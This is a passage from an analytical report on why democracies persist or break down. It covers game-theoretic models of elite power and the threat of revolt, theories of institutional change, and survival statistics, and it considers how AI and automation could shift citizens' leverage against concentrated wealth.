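A constitution can help by giving citizens focal points, which make clear in advance what counts as an attack. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast 2015) argues that a durable constitution does this and also lowers the stakes of politics, so that the losers have less reason to fight. According to *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (Mittal and Weingast 2013), the American system was self-enforcing by about 1800 except over slavery. But Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of only 16 years. A country can replace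 its constitution and stay democratic, so this figure overstates how fragile democracy is, but a written constitution clearly isn't enough to produce the right expectations.

### Why the threat of revolt needs elections

Fearon thinks earlier theories fail to explain why citizens would use the threat of revolt to force a ruler to hold elections, rather than to get the policies they want directly. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, for instance, a dictator with the median voter's preferences would serve the poor just as well as elections would.

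Fearon argues that citizens need information. In his model, a ruler divides up a yearly revenue *v*, and at least *k* citizens must protest to remove the ruler. If everyone can see how the ruler treats everyone else, the threat of revolt is enough to restrain the ruler. Citizens can then obtain up to δ*v* a year between them, where δ is the weight people put on next year (β in Acemoglu and Robinson's model). With a revenue of 100 and δ at 0.9, that is 90. Keeping the other 10 every year is worth 100 to the ruler, the same as seizing 100 once and losing office.

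The bargain fails if citizens can see only their own treatment and small protests go unnoticed. The ruler can then cheat people one at a time, since a single victim's protest achieves nothing. Fearon shows that in this situation, without elections, citizens get nothing in every peaceful equilibrium.

Elections solve the problem because everyone knows when one is due and notices if the ruler cancels it. When it takes place, citizens vote according to how the ruler has treated them, and the count turns millions of private experiences into one public result. If the ruler loses and refuses to leave, each citizen knows that all the others have seen it too and that it is time to protest. A ruler who expects protests will step down, so nobody has to revolt.

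Some evidence suggests that public signals matter in this way. *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy*, a study of international election observers, finds that protests after elections are more likely and last longer when observers issue a negative report. That fits Fearon's account, but observers presumably criticise the worst elections most, and people might have protested against those anyway.

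### What gives resistance its force

Weingast's and Fearon's models assume that enough people acting together can remove a ruler, but don't explain where that ability comes from. In practice, much of it comes from material leverage, including soldiers' ability to refuse orders, although judges, officials and foreign governments can help too.

Suppose that united resistance no longer works. The cell in the table where both groups resist becomes A 0, B 0, ruler 10. Each group is now better off not resisting, whatever the other does, so the democratic equilibrium disappears. Mutual trust can't restore it, because trust only helps people coordinate on something that works. An election could still show everyone that the ruler had lost, but they could do nothing about it. If leverage falls to zero, then, the theory of self-enforcing democracy makes the same prediction as determinism, even though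 people often treat it as a theory of persistence.

A partial loss is more realistic. Let *s* be the chance that united resistance succeeds. A ruler who expects both groups to resist gets 10(1 − *s*) on average by cancelling the election, which is less than 4 if *s* is above 0.6. The groups are willing to resist if 6*s* exceeds 2, or *s* is above one-third. So *s* can fall from 1 to just over 0.6 without any visible effect. Between 0.6 and one-third, the ruler cancels elections and the groups resist, sometimes successfully. Below one-third, they submit. From decades of peaceful elections, an observer could infer that *s* was above 0.6, but not by how much.

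Fearon also sets out an argument of Adam Przeworski's in which two parties, the rich and the poor, can either compete in elections or fight for permanent control. Let *q* be the chance that the rich would win the fight and α the share of the country's resources that fighting would destroy. Both sides prefer elections if the chance *p* that the rich win an election satisfies

(1 − α)*q* ≤ *p* ≤ (1 − α)*q* + α.

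Each side's chance of winning elections must therefore be fairly close to its chance of winning by force. If α is 0.3 and the two sides are equally strong, democracy is stable when the rich win between 35% and 65% of elections. If automated weapons raise *q* to 95%, the range shifts to about 67% to 97%. If such weapons also make a takeover nearly bloodless, so that α is 0.05, the range narrows to about 90% to 95%. Elections could survive under those conditions, but the stronger side would win nearly all of them, which comes close to a captured democracy.

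Groups other than workers could also resist a ruler. Fearon allows that the "citizens" in his model could be organised groups, such as the army, or branches of government that police one another. A ruler with an automated army would still depend on the people who maintain and command it. But Fearon's model also has equilibria in which a group just large enough to remove the ruler gets paid and everyone else gets nothing. The smaller that group can be, the more each member can get. Engineers and officers might therefore keep their own bargain with the ruler without protecting anyone else's vote. To protect other people's votes, they would need some attachment to democracy for its own sake. Economists count this attachment as part of democratic capital, and Fearon deliberately leaves it out of his model.

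### How a stable institution can fail suddenly

Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, explain how an institution can weaken the conditions it depends on while everyone still follows its rules. They call these conditions *quasi-parameters*. People treat them as fixed when making short-term decisions, but the institution slowly changes them. The institution reinforces itself if these changes widen the range of circumstances in which people would follow its rules, and undermines itself if they narrow that range.

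When an institution's original causes fade, people still have sensible reasons to carry on as before. They can't observe most of what matters, such as other people's resources and intentions, so they treat past behaviour as the best guide to future behaviour. They also pay little attention to routines that seem to work. Even someone who notices the change may gain nothing by acting alone while everyone else expects the old behaviour.

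Greif and Laitin's main example is medieval Genoa, where rival clans governed jointly from about 1096 because each feared the others' strength. Their cooperation brought trade, which made the city more worth seizing. From 1154 the threat of Emperor Frederick Barbarossa kept the clans together while the city's wealth grew. When wars in Germany distracted him in 1164, the outside threat was as low as it had been before 1154, but there was now much more to seize, and the clans went to war.

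In 1194, under pressure from a later emperor, they agreed to hire a *podestà*, an outsider who governed for a year with his own soldiers. He received a high wage at the end of his term. A clan that had seized the city would have had no reason to pay it, so he had good reason to keep any clan from winning. This restored peace for a time, but the clans kept arming themselves and recruiting followers, and the new system eventually collapsed too. In Venice, by contrast, the political rules gradually weakened attachment to the clans.

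Greif and Laitin's formal model shows why the end can be so abrupt. Two players each gain *b* a year from cooperating. A player who cheats gains an extra *e* once, after which cooperation ends and both get nothing. Players who expect *b* to stay the same keep cooperating as long as

*b* ≥ *e*(1 − δ)/δ.

Suppose *e* is 5 and δ is 0.8, which puts the threshold at 1.25. If *b* starts at 10 and falls by 0.5 with each year of cooperation, the players cooperate for 18 years and stop in the nineteenth. By year 18 the benefit has fallen by 85%, but someone who looked only at the players' behaviour would have seen no change.

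That result requires players who don't see the decline coming. If both know that cooperation will end in year 19, each has a reason to cheat in year 18, then in year 17, and so on back to the first year, so cooperation never starts. Foresight can therefore remove the lag, but it can also give people time to repair the institution, as the Genoese did when they hired the *podestà*. A long lag between the loss of leverage and the loss of democracy is more likely if the powerful don't notice that others have lost leverage, and public discussion of AI makes it harder to assume they won't.

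Strictly speaking, citizens' leverage is a quasi-parameter only if democracy helps to reduce it, perhaps by funding automation research. If the machines came from abroad, the loss of leverage would be an ordinary outside shock. Behaviour would lag behind conditions for the same reasons in both cases.

### Change without repeal

Some institutions change gradually rather than staying intact until they collapse. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen's *Beyond Continuity* (2005) and James Mahoney and Thelen's *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010) describe how such changes can add up to a transformation, through processes such as displacement, layering, conversion and drift.

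In displacement, new rules replace old ones. Hubert Humphrey won the Democratic presidential nomination in 1968 without competing in any primaries, because party leaders controlled most of the delegates to the national convention. After the party changed its rules, primaries became the main way of choosing the nominee. The convention still votes, but voters have usually decided the nomination months before.

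In layering, people add new rules without removing the old ones. Britain's House of Lords consisted mainly of hereditary members until a 1958 law allowed the government to appoint members for life. The law expelled no hereditary peers, but over the following decades the life peers came to do most of the chamber's work.

In conversion, people use existing rules for a new purpose. The US Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890 mainly to control business monopolies, but in 1908 the Supreme Court applied it to a hatters' union that had organised a boycott.

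Drift happens when the rules stay the same but changes in the world alter their effect. Jacob Hacker developed the idea in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004). He argued that American social programmes had mostly survived attempts to cut them, but covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced as jobs and families became less secure. Opponents who lacked the votes to repeal a programme could weaken it by blocking updates. Voting rules can drift as well. Before the reform of 1832, the almost deserted English borough of Old Sarum elected two members of parliament, while Manchester, by then a major industrial town, had none of its own.

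Mahoney and Thelen argue that the likely form of change depends on whether an institution's defenders can block formal reform and how much discretion people have in applying its rules. Strong defenders make layering and drift more likely, while weak ones leave room for displacement and conversion. The right to vote usually has strong defenders, so on this theory a rich democracy whose citizens had little leverage would probably keep its elections, but their effect would change. For example, its parliament might keep full power to tax wages when hardly anyone earned a wage. If most revenue came from a few companies that could threaten to leave, the real decisions about tax might be made in private negotiations with them, and a count of legal changes would miss this.

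### Predicting when a path will end

The main criticism of path dependence is that its supporters can explain almost anything afterwards, by crediting increasing returns when an institution survives and a critical juncture when it changes. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* argues that this literature has no theory of causality, so it is hard to know what researchers mean when they call an event a critical juncture for some outcome.

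The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that people rarely stay on a bad path when someone could profit by leaving it. Pierson replies that this depends on investors and patents, and that nobody can patent a better constitution. His reply is a good answer for reforms that would benefit the whole public, but it is less reassuring about a change that would benefit a few owners of automated industry and harm everyone else, because those owners could keep the gains and would be few enough to organise.

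Pierson concedes that no path is permanent and that continuity lasts only "until something erodes or swamps the mechanisms of reproduction". A researcher who knows what reproduces an institution should therefore also know what would threaten it. Greif and Laitin recount Thelen's example of the parties that dominated Sweden and Italy after the Second World War. The Swedish party relied on its record in government and recovered after losing an election, while the Italian party relied on patronage and fell apart. Thelen drew this contrast with hindsight, but an observer could have seen what each party depended on well before either lost.

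Greif and Laitin accept this approach but think Pierson is too vague about which conditions keep an institution stable. They also point out that an institution can become less beneficial and more secure at the same time. Public pensions help people live longer and give them less reason to have children, so each worker has to support more retired people. The return on contributions falls, but more voters want to protect pensions. In an automated country where most people lived on public payments, a huge majority would want to keep them, but that majority could protect the payments only while votes still decided policy.

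Forecasts would be the best reply to the criticism, and Greif and Laitin offer one that later data could refute. They expected the political divide between Estonians and Russian-speakers in Estonia to weaken as young Russian-speakers learned Estonian. Neither they nor Pierson offer a comparable forecast for democracy, which would have to state how much leverage citizens can lose before rulers stop accepting election results.

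## A formal model with both forces in it

*Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, working paper 2006, article 2008) models votes and wealth in a single contest, so that their effects can be compared and the value of a vote to people with little other power can be assessed. Depending on a few quantities, the model can produce a country in which the vote changes nothing, or one in which democracy is permanent. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) listed the article among the work on institutions by that year's winners of the economics prize.

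### The contest

The model has a small elite of *M* members and a much larger number of citizens. The country begins each period as either a democracy (D) or a dictatorship (N, for nondemocracy). Each member of the elite decides how much to spend on political power, for instance by lobbying, bribing politicians or hiring gunmen. If each spends θ, the elite's power is φ*M*θ, where φ is the power that one unit of money buys.

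Citizens' power is ω in a dictatorship and ω + η in a democracy. The term ω is de facto power, which depends on how well citizens organise in that period. This varies at random, and the elite has to choose its spending before it knows the outcome. The term η is the de jure power that democracy adds. It includes the formal weight of a majority and the help of parties, which organise people who would struggle to organise themselves.

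The stronger side chooses the economic rules for this period and the regime for the next. In Acemoglu and Robinson's working paper, the elite are landowners, who hold wages down and keep or restore dictatorship when they are stronger. If the citizens are stronger, they choose competitive wages and democracy.

The numbers in this example are this report's own illustration and don't come from Acemoglu and Robinson. Let the elite have 10 members, who together gain 10 per period from controlling the economic rules, or 1 each. Next period counts for 0.9 as much as this one. Let φ be 2 and η be 10. Let ω follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so the chance that it exceeds any positive number *x* is e^(−*x*). Citizens are then usually badly organised and occasionally very well organised.

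### Why the vote can change nothing

Each member of the elite keeps spending until one more unit of money would return no more than 1 unit. The return is the extra chance of winning that the money buys, multiplied by *W*, the value of a win to that member. *W* includes this period's gain and the advantage of starting the next period in a dictatorship.

One more unit of money buys φ units of power, but this changes the result only if the two sides are almost level. Let *f*(*x*) be the density of ω at *x*, which measures how likely ω is to fall close to *x*. Spending then settles where

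φ *f*(φ*M*θ(N)) *W* = 1 in a dictatorship, and

φ *f*(φ*M*θ(D) − η) *W* = 1 in a democracy.

The elite is after the same prize under both regimes, so φ and *W* are the same in both equations, and *f* must be the same too. The density has a single peak, and spending always settles on the falling side of it, where *f* never takes the same value twice. The two expressions inside *f* must therefore be equal:

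φ*M*θ(D) − η = φ*M*θ(N), which gives θ(D) = θ(N) + η/(φ*M*).

The elite finds it worthwhile to spend just enough extra in a democracy to cancel the power of the vote. In the example, each member spends about 0.05 per period in a dictatorship and 0.55 in a democracy. This raises the elite's power from about 1.1 to 11.1, while the vote raises the citizens' power by 10. The elite therefore wins about 66% of contests under either regime, a result Acemoglu and Robinson call *invariance*. The vote still has real force, since an elite that spent only 0.05 per member in a democracy would lose every time.

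Invariance is clearly wrong as a description of regimes. In the example, the transition rate *a* (the chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy) is 34% and *b* (the chance of the reverse) is 66%. They add up to one, so next period's regime doesn't depend on this period's. In the historical data for richer democracies, the two rates add up to only about 2% a year.

Invariance is a better description of economic rules, which are what Acemoglu and Robinson mainly wanted to explain. Their leading case is the American South, where plantations and low wages outlived slavery. The working paper cites Jonathan Wiener's study of five Alabama counties, where 18 of the 25 planters with the most land in 1870 came from families that had belonged to the elite in 1860, before the Civil War.

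Exact cancellation also requires that money buy as much power in a democracy as in a dictatorship, that each further unit of spending cost the same as the last, and that the vote add a fixed amount to citizens' power. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore treat full invariance as a special case. In the more general result, the elite's extra spending cancels part of the vote's effect.

Oddly, under the same assumptions, the elite wins more often when the vote is stronger. In the example, it wins 50% of contests when the vote gives no advantage (η = 0), 59% when η is 5, and 66% when η is 10. A stronger vote makes democracy worse for the elite, so each member spends more to avoid it. Acemoglu and Robinson say that the effect could go either way under other assumptions, so it is a weak argument against modest reforms, though a better one for checking how an elite will respond before counting a new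 right as a gain.

### Three ways out of invariance

The first departure from invariance is *state dependence*. Suppose money buys less power in a democracy because newspapers expose bribes and courts break up private militias. If φ is 1.5 in a democracy and still 2 in a dictatorship, the elite wins 62% of contests in a democracy and 71% in a dictatorship. A country is then more likely to be democratic next period if it is democratic now.

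The working paper also derives state dependence in another way. An elite that takes over a democracy may need time to undo its economic laws, so it gains less from the takeover at first. But this delay also makes dictatorships harder to end. Their rulers know that if they lose power and later regain it, they will have to wait for the full benefits, so they spend more on keeping power.

*Captured democracy* arises when ending elections takes more power than controlling economic policy. To end elections, the elite needs an extra margin of power, ξ. If the elite wins by less than ξ in a democracy, it sets the economic rules but elections continue. Dictatorships have the same protection, because citizens who win narrowly can raise wages but can't introduce elections.

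With ξ at 1 and φ back at 2 under both regimes, the elite sets the economic rules in 78% of democratic periods but only 58% of dictatorial ones. ξ already protects a dictatorship, so further spending adds little to its security. In a democracy, further spending might get the elite past the margin and end elections. The elite therefore spends much more in a democracy and, as a side effect, sets the economic rules more often.

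Citizens in the model are economically worse off in such a democracy than under dictatorship. They defend it only because it gives them something else, which in the 2008 article is control over which public services the government provides. The finding that they are worse off depends on the assumed distribution of ω, and under other assumptions the elite may control policy less often in a democracy than in a dictatorship. A more robust finding is that elections can survive without citizens controlling economic policy, because preserving elections and controlling policy require different amounts of power.

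Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate capture with Colombia, where the Liberal and Conservative parties first competed in 1850. For 16 years from 1958, the two parties split the legislature equally and took turns in the presidency. After a new party, the Unión Patriótica, won 14 seats in the national legislature in 1986, more than 500 of its members were murdered within about two years, according to Amnesty International figures cited in the working paper. This kind of capture can end, however. In 2022, Colombians elected Gustavo Petro, a former guerrilla, as president.

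Acemoglu and Robinson's Liberian example is less convincing. A party run by descendants of freed American slaves, who made up 3–5% of the population by the 1960s, dominated the country for about a century. They call Liberia's political system fully democratic from 1944, but also say the party stayed in power through fraud and violence. By the definition of electoral democracy used here, Liberia was an autocracy that held elections. They say their historical cases illustrate the model rather than test it.

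In the third departure, democracy becomes an *absorbing state*, a state that a country never leaves once it has entered. This can happen when η is so large that members of the elite stop spending on power in a democracy. The table compares all four outcomes, with η set to 10 in each.

| Version of the model | Elite sets economic rules in a dictatorship | Elite sets economic rules in a democracy | Chance that a democracy survives the period |
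|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | 66% | 66% | 34% |
| State dependence (φ is 1.5 in a democracy) | 71% | 62% | 38% |
| Captured democracy (ξ is 1) | 58% | 78% | 59% |
| Absorbing democracy | 89% | 0% | 100% |

Permanent democracy is also the hardest kind to reach, because an elite that expects never to regain power defends its dictatorship more fiercely. In the example, the elite succeeds 89% of the time.

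The first and last rows of the table use the same numbers and differ only in what members of the elite expect of one another. If each thinks the others will spend, the contest will be close and it makes sense to contribute. If each thinks the others will spend nothing, anyone who wants to end democracy has to pay for it alone. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that whether a democracy becomes permanent may depend on such expectations. In Weingast's game, the citizens' failure to coordinate let a ruler cancel elections, whereas here the elite's failure to coordinate keeps elections going.

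### How strong the vote has to be

Acemoglu and Robinson's condition for an absorbing democracy is that the advantage of the vote must outweigh the worst disorganisation citizens could suffer. Their proof shows that a small contribution then can't win a contest in which nobody else is spending, but it doesn't rule out large contributions. A single rich member might still gain from one huge bid that overcomes the advantage of the vote. In the example, ω is never below zero, so any positive η meets their condition, and a tiny η can't be enough to make a democracy safe.

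To find out what is enough, suppose that nobody else spends anything. A lone bidder has to spend η/φ just to cancel the vote, and then somewhat more to have a good chance of beating ω. The bidder's best choice brings an average profit of

*W* − [1 + η + ln(φ*W*)]/φ.

Nobody bids if this is zero or less, so a democracy without elite spending can exist when

η ≥ φ*W* − 1 − ln(φ*W*).

*W* depends on conditions in the dictatorship that would follow. If φ is 2, each member would spend about 0.11 per period there and the elite would keep power 89% of the time, which makes *W* about 4.51. The vote must then be worth at least 9.02 − 1 − 2.20, or about 5.8. At that value, the best lone bid costs 4.0 and has an 89% chance of winning 4.51, so it just breaks even.

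If φ is 4, the elite keeps a dictatorship 96% of the time at lower cost, and *W* rises to about 7.0. The required η is then 28.0 − 1 − 3.3, or about 24. Doubling the power that money buys roughly quadruples the strength the vote needs, because a takeover costs less and is worth more afterwards.

A constitution that gives citizens an η of 10 can therefore be safe when φ is 2 and unsafe when φ is 4, even if its text stays the same. It would become unsafe suddenly. As φ rises from 2 to about 2.5, a democracy in which nobody spends on taking power remains possible, and an outside observer would see no sign of trouble. Just above 2.5, a lone bid for power becomes profitable. The only remaining outcome in which all members behave alike is one where they all spend, and they win about 70% of contests.

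Passing the test doesn't guarantee safety. With φ at 2, the outcome in which the whole elite spends remains possible until η reaches about 78. The elite is better off in that outcome, so its members have good reason to try to coordinate. 5.8 is the least that a democracy needs when its elite is disorganised.

### What AI would change

Acemoglu and Robinson's model doesn't include AI, but AI could alter most of its quantities. The table shows how strong the vote must be to deter a lone bidder after various changes to the example, starting from φ = 2.

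| Change to the example | Smallest η that deters a lone bidder |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8 |
| Average ω falls from 1 to 0.5 | 12 |
| Five members share the same total prize, instead of ten | 21 |
| φ doubles, or the prize doubles | 24 |
| The ten members act as one | 140 |

AI would probably affect φ most directly. If software can write persuasive messages for every voter, watch opponents and fly armed drones, a given sum of money may buy far more power than it used to. But φ can differ between regimes, and a democracy has some control over its own. If φ doubled to 4 in dictatorships while laws on bribery, surveillance and private force held it at 2 in democracies, the vote would need a strength of only about 10 instead of 24. AI might also help enforce those laws by tracing hidden payments.

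Automation would lower ω by taking away people's ability to strike or to refuse to fight, but in the example this matters less than a rise in φ. Even if ω fell to zero, so that citizens had no de facto power, an η above 20 would still deter a lone bidder. That looks like a striking result in favor of institutional persistence, since the vote alone would protect citizens.

However, the model assumes much of that result. It treats η as a fixed number and includes no reason why a majority of ballots should be able to defeat money and weapons. If the vote gets its force from material leverage, as a determinist would argue, η falls along with ω and the protection disappears. If its force comes from judges, rival parties and habits of obedience to the law, η could stay high after most people have lost their jobs. Determinists and their opponents disagree largely about how much η depends on ω, which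 the model doesn't settle.

AI could also change η without any change in election law. Replacing soldiers and civil servants with machines would remove people who might side with the voters. But cheap AI assistants could help parties organise supporters who have little money or time, which would make the same right to vote more effective.

The concentration of ownership may matter as much as weapons. A smaller elite has less trouble with free riders because each member gets a larger share of the gains from victory. In the example, halving the number of members while keeping the total prize the same has nearly as large an effect as doubling φ. If the ten could act as one, the vote would need to be about 24 times stronger than at the start. The working paper finds that such close cooperation is possible if members care enough about the future, since they can punish anyone who fails to contribute.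 A handful of firms that owned an economy's machines could therefore endanger democracy even if AI made no difference to lobbying or fighting, though owners who competed fiercely might be slow to cooperate.

### A prize other than cheap labour

Taken literally, the model implies that full automation would remove the main threat to democracy. The elite in the model wants power so that it can underpay workers. In the 2008 article, its gain is a fraction of what those workers produce, so if labour were worth nothing, the elite would gain nothing by controlling the labour market.

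This reading has some historical support. Mechanical cotton pickers came into use in the American South in 1949 and by the end of the 1950s were harvesting half the crop in the main cotton states. In the same years, landowners' profits came to depend less on Black workers, and the repressive order began to weaken. The working paper gives several other causes, including mass migration out of the region, the civil rights movement and federal action such as the Voting Rights Act of 1965. It also leaves open whether machines made landowners willing to let workers go or the loss of workers led them to buy machines. Those who left could find jobs elsewhere, which people in a fully automated economy could not.

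But an elite that doesn't need workers would still have its machines' income to protect, since voters could tax it. Acemoglu and Robinson allow for this by saying that the rules citizens prefer might be redistributive. The prize then becomes the tax that the elite avoids by controlling policy, and the equations stay the same. In the example, doubling this prize raises the required strength of the vote exactly as much as doubling φ does. If AI made the owners of machines enormously rich and voters wanted a large share, the prize could grow many times over.

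The new interpretation also lets voters decide how heavily to tax, whereas citizens who win a contest in the original model get competitive wages. With φ at 2 and η at 10, voters could take up to about 12.5 per period from the ten owners before a lone bid became profitable. If φ doubled, the limit would fall to about 6.2. Voters who understood this could keep their democracy safe by taxing less. Elections would continue and nobody would need to pay bribes, but the owners' potential power would still set the tax rate.

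The model's treatment of citizens is a more serious limitation. The working paper assumes that citizens can't organise to build up power. The 2008 article lets them spend on power too, but finds that they never do if they greatly outnumber the elite, because each would gain too little from a victory. This result might not hold if the same spending bought citizens much more power than it bought the elite. AI could conceivably have that effect by making it cheaper to organise large groups, although the elite would presumably have access to the same tools.

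The model also draws ω afresh each period, so a good year for citizens' organisations doesn't help them the next. Real unions and parties keep their members, funds and experience, and they can decline for decades. In a version that included this, the loss of leverage would be slower but harder to reverse.

### Fear of the next change

All members of the elite in this model want the same thing. In their essay on institutional change, Acemoglu and colleagues consider groups with different interests and describe what they call *strategic stability*, where institutions can persist because a group that would like to reform them fears the further changes that would follow.

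Suppose, to take an invented case, that the owners of medium-sized firms have the deciding say over whether a country keeps universal suffrage. Democracy is worth 5 a year to them, because they pay high taxes. They would prefer to restrict the vote to property owners, which would be worth 7. But under a restricted vote the largest firms would soon be strong enough to take over completely, and that would leave the medium-sized owners with 2. If next year counts for 0.9 as much as this one, the reform is worth

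7 + 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 25,

while keeping democracy is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. They keep a system that they don't particularly like.

This kind of persistence doesn't require workers to have leverage or anyone to love democracy. It could survive automation, as long as the people who fear the next change still have enough power to prevent the first one. If AI lets the largest firms do without medium-sized ones, or without the officers and engineers who might be in the same position, their fear will no longer protect anyone. The protection would also fail if the largest firms could credibly promise to stop at the restricted vote.

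Concern for the future has opposite effects in the two theories. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a more patient elite spends more on power because it also gains control of next period's regime. In the example of the medium-sized owners, patience protects democracy, because the owners would choose the reform only if they weighted next year less than 0.4 times as much as this year. Whether far-sighted elites are good or bad for democracy therefore depends on whether they expect to control the regime that follows.

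Acemoglu and colleagues think path-dependent change is more common, and in it initial conditions also affect how institutions respond to a shock. In the contest model, for example, two democracies could both have a φ of 2 and no spending on taking power, while one has an η of 10 and the other an η of 30. Both hold peaceful elections, and a record of past breakdowns would not distinguish them. If AI then raises φ to 4 in both, the democracy with an η of 30 can carry on as before, but in the one with an η of 10 the elite wins about 80% of contests.

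## Statistics on which democracies last

Nobody can directly measure how much power money buys in a real country, or how much force a vote has, so most empirical work starts from outcomes. Researchers list past and present democracies, record which ones broke down and when, and look for what the survivors had in common.

### How a survival study works

A survival study, or hazard study, estimates the chance that something that has lasted until now will end in the next year. For democracies, the simplest method is to divide the number of breakdowns by the number of *democracy-years*, the total years that all the democracies in the data were at risk of breaking down.

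Suppose a researcher follows ten democracies for 20 years. Two break down after ten years and the other eight survive all 20. That gives a combined 180 years of democracy, so the yearly risk of breakdown is 2/180, or about 1.1%. If the risk is constant, a democracy's expected life is one divided by the risk, or 90 years. The researcher observed no democracy for more than 20 years, so this estimate depends on the assumption that later years will resemble the observed ones.

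### The income threshold

Przeworski and Limongi applied this method to income. Their data for 1950 to 1990 contain 39 breakdowns in 1,611 democracy-years.

| Income per head (1985 dollars) | Democracy-years | Breakdowns | Yearly risk | Expected life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% | 8 years |
| 1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% | 18 years |
| 2,001–3,000 | 184 | 7 | 3.8% | 26 years |
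| 3,001–4,000 | 150 | 5 | 3.3% | 30 years |
| 4,001–5,000 | 107 | 2 | 1.9% | 54 years |
| 5,001–6,000 | 113 | 1 | 0.9% | 113 years |
| 6,001–7,000 | 121 | 1 | 0.8% | 121 years |
| Over 7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% | – |

The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, where income per person was $6,055 (very roughly $18,000 in today's prices) in 1975, the year before a military coup. Above that level, 32 democracies lasted a combined 736 years without a breakdown, and Przeworski and Limongi concluded that such democracies could be expected to last forever.

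That conclusion is too strong. If the true risk were 0.4% a year, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no breakdowns in 736 years, and at that rate a third of rich democracies would fail within a century. The 0.23% yearly risk for countries above $5,000 is also uncertain, because it is based on two breakdowns, both in Argentina.

Recessions are dangerous mainly for poorer democracies. Across all income levels, a democracy's risk of falling in a given year was 5.2% if incomes had failed to grow the year before and 1.6% if they had grown. But democracies with incomes above $7,000 had a combined 107 years without growth, and none fell the year after.

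Przeworski and Limongi classify countries as democracies or dictatorships, and count a democracy as ended when there is a coup or when an incumbent unconstitutionally closes the legislature and rewrites the rules. Under these rules, a country could easily still count as a democracy while an elected leader slowly takes over the courts and the press, so the threshold is mostly evidence about sudden seizures of power. V-Dem, which also rates the quality of elections, reclassified Hungary as an electoral autocracy for 2018, when Hungary's income was well above Argentina's in 1975.

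Przeworski and Limongi suggest that wealth makes a fight for permanent control less attractive than sharing income through elections. An extra dollar matters less to people who already have plenty, so in a rich country the winner gains less from taking everything. This explanation doesn't depend on anyone needing workers, so it could still hold after automation, provided the income from machines reached every faction able to start a fight.

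### What income stands for

In *Endogenous Democratization*, Boix and Stokes (2003) point out that the same reasoning should make rich dictators more willing to hold elections, and that a rich country is a bigger prize for whoever seizes it. But their main reply is empirical. They re-estimated the central model of *Democracy and Development* (2000), in which Przeworski, Limongi and two colleagues extended the earlier article, and got nearly identical results. Income lowered the risk of breakdown even after they controlled for growth, religion, colonial history and other factors. Countries with earlier breakdowns were more likely to have another.

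They then extended the data back to 1850. Before 1950, higher income made transitions to democracy much more likely but did far less to prevent breakdowns. This suggests that the protection rich democracies enjoyed after World War II is not a general law. The pre-war data are a weak test of the threshold, though, because few countries were then rich enough to be near it. Przeworski and Limongi guess that German income was only about $1,500 a head, in 1985 dollars, when democracy fell there in 1933.

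Boix and Stokes think income is mostly a stand-in for other things. Before 1950, about 90% of countries with incomes above $4,000 were democracies, compared with about half afterwards, which would be odd if income itself were the cause. When they added a measure of literacy and student numbers, income's effect on democratic survival fell by half. Przeworski and Limongi had found that income mattered much more than education, but they used years of schooling and only post-war data, so the result depends on the period and the measure.

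Democracy's survival also depended on farm ownership and industry. Boix and Stokes put the yearly risk of breakdown as high as 20% in a poor agrarian country with land concentrated in a few hands. The risk fell to almost nothing where families owned most of the land. It fell just as far as countries industrialised and people moved to cities, even where land remained very unequally divided.

They interpret all this as evidence that economic equality protects democracy. A determinist could reasonably interpret the industrial result differently, since factories and cities gather workers whom employers need and who can strike. But industry and cities also bring newspapers, schools and capital that can move abroad, and the data don't separate these effects.

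### Comparing countries with themselves

Norway is richer and more democratic than Benin, but the two countries differ in many other ways. *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) tries to remove those differences with *country fixed effects*, which compare each country with itself. For example, it examines whether Colombia becomes more democratic when it grows richer, instead of whether it is less democratic than the United States.

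They measure democracy on a scale from 0 to 1, at five-year intervals from 1960 to 2000. Without fixed effects, the coefficient on income is 0.072, so a 10% rise in income goes with a rise of just under 0.007 in the score five years later. With fixed effects, the coefficient falls to 0.010, with a standard error of 0.035, so it is indistinguishable from zero.

That study measures the level of democracy, and a country's score can fall slightly without its democracy breaking down. *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* (2007), a companion paper by the same four economists, examines whether democracies survive. It finds more coups in democracies that were poorer than the world average, but not in democracies that were poorer than usual for their own country. It then jointly estimates the chances of entering and leaving democracy. Because fixed effects would bias this kind of model, it controls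 for each country's average income, and again finds no clear effect of income on either chance.

Persson and Tabellini (2006) reached a different answer with similar methods. In *Democratic Capital*, they compared countries with themselves over a much longer period and called income's protective effect very robust. In slides from a few months later, they said the effect varied with the specification, so the question remains open.

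With fixed effects, a country that has been rich and democratic throughout the data also provides little evidence about what would happen if it changed. These results cast doubt on the idea that another decade of growth makes a democracy safer, but they aren't evidence that Norway's democracy is more fragile than it seemed. If income never protected democracy, the enormous wealth of an automated economy won't protect it either.

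In the companion paper, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that income and democracy both result from paths that countries entered long ago. Among former colonies, the lasting differences in democracy that their method identifies correlate closely with how deadly the place was for European settlers, how densely populated it was before colonisation, when it became independent, and how constrained its first rulers were. This looks like persistence over centuries, but the paths began in material conditions, since Europeans set up coercive institutions where there were many people to exploit.

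Morgan Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) gives a reason for caution about regressions like these, which explain present conditions by events in the distant past. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so a hundred neighbouring districts provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated ones. Standard tests that ignore this can make a coincidence look like a near-certain relationship. Kelly took 27 persistence studies from leading journals and replaced the main historical variable in each with artificial noise that varied smoothly across the map. In most of the studies, the noise often explained the modern outcome better than the historical variable did.

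Kelly's result means that very high statistical significance is weak evidence for persistence unless the researcher has checked for this problem, though it doesn't show that history is unimportant. Survival studies are less exposed because they also use the timing of breakdowns. They are still partly exposed, since coups often come in regional waves and breakdowns in the same wave aren't independent pieces of evidence.

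### Democratic capital

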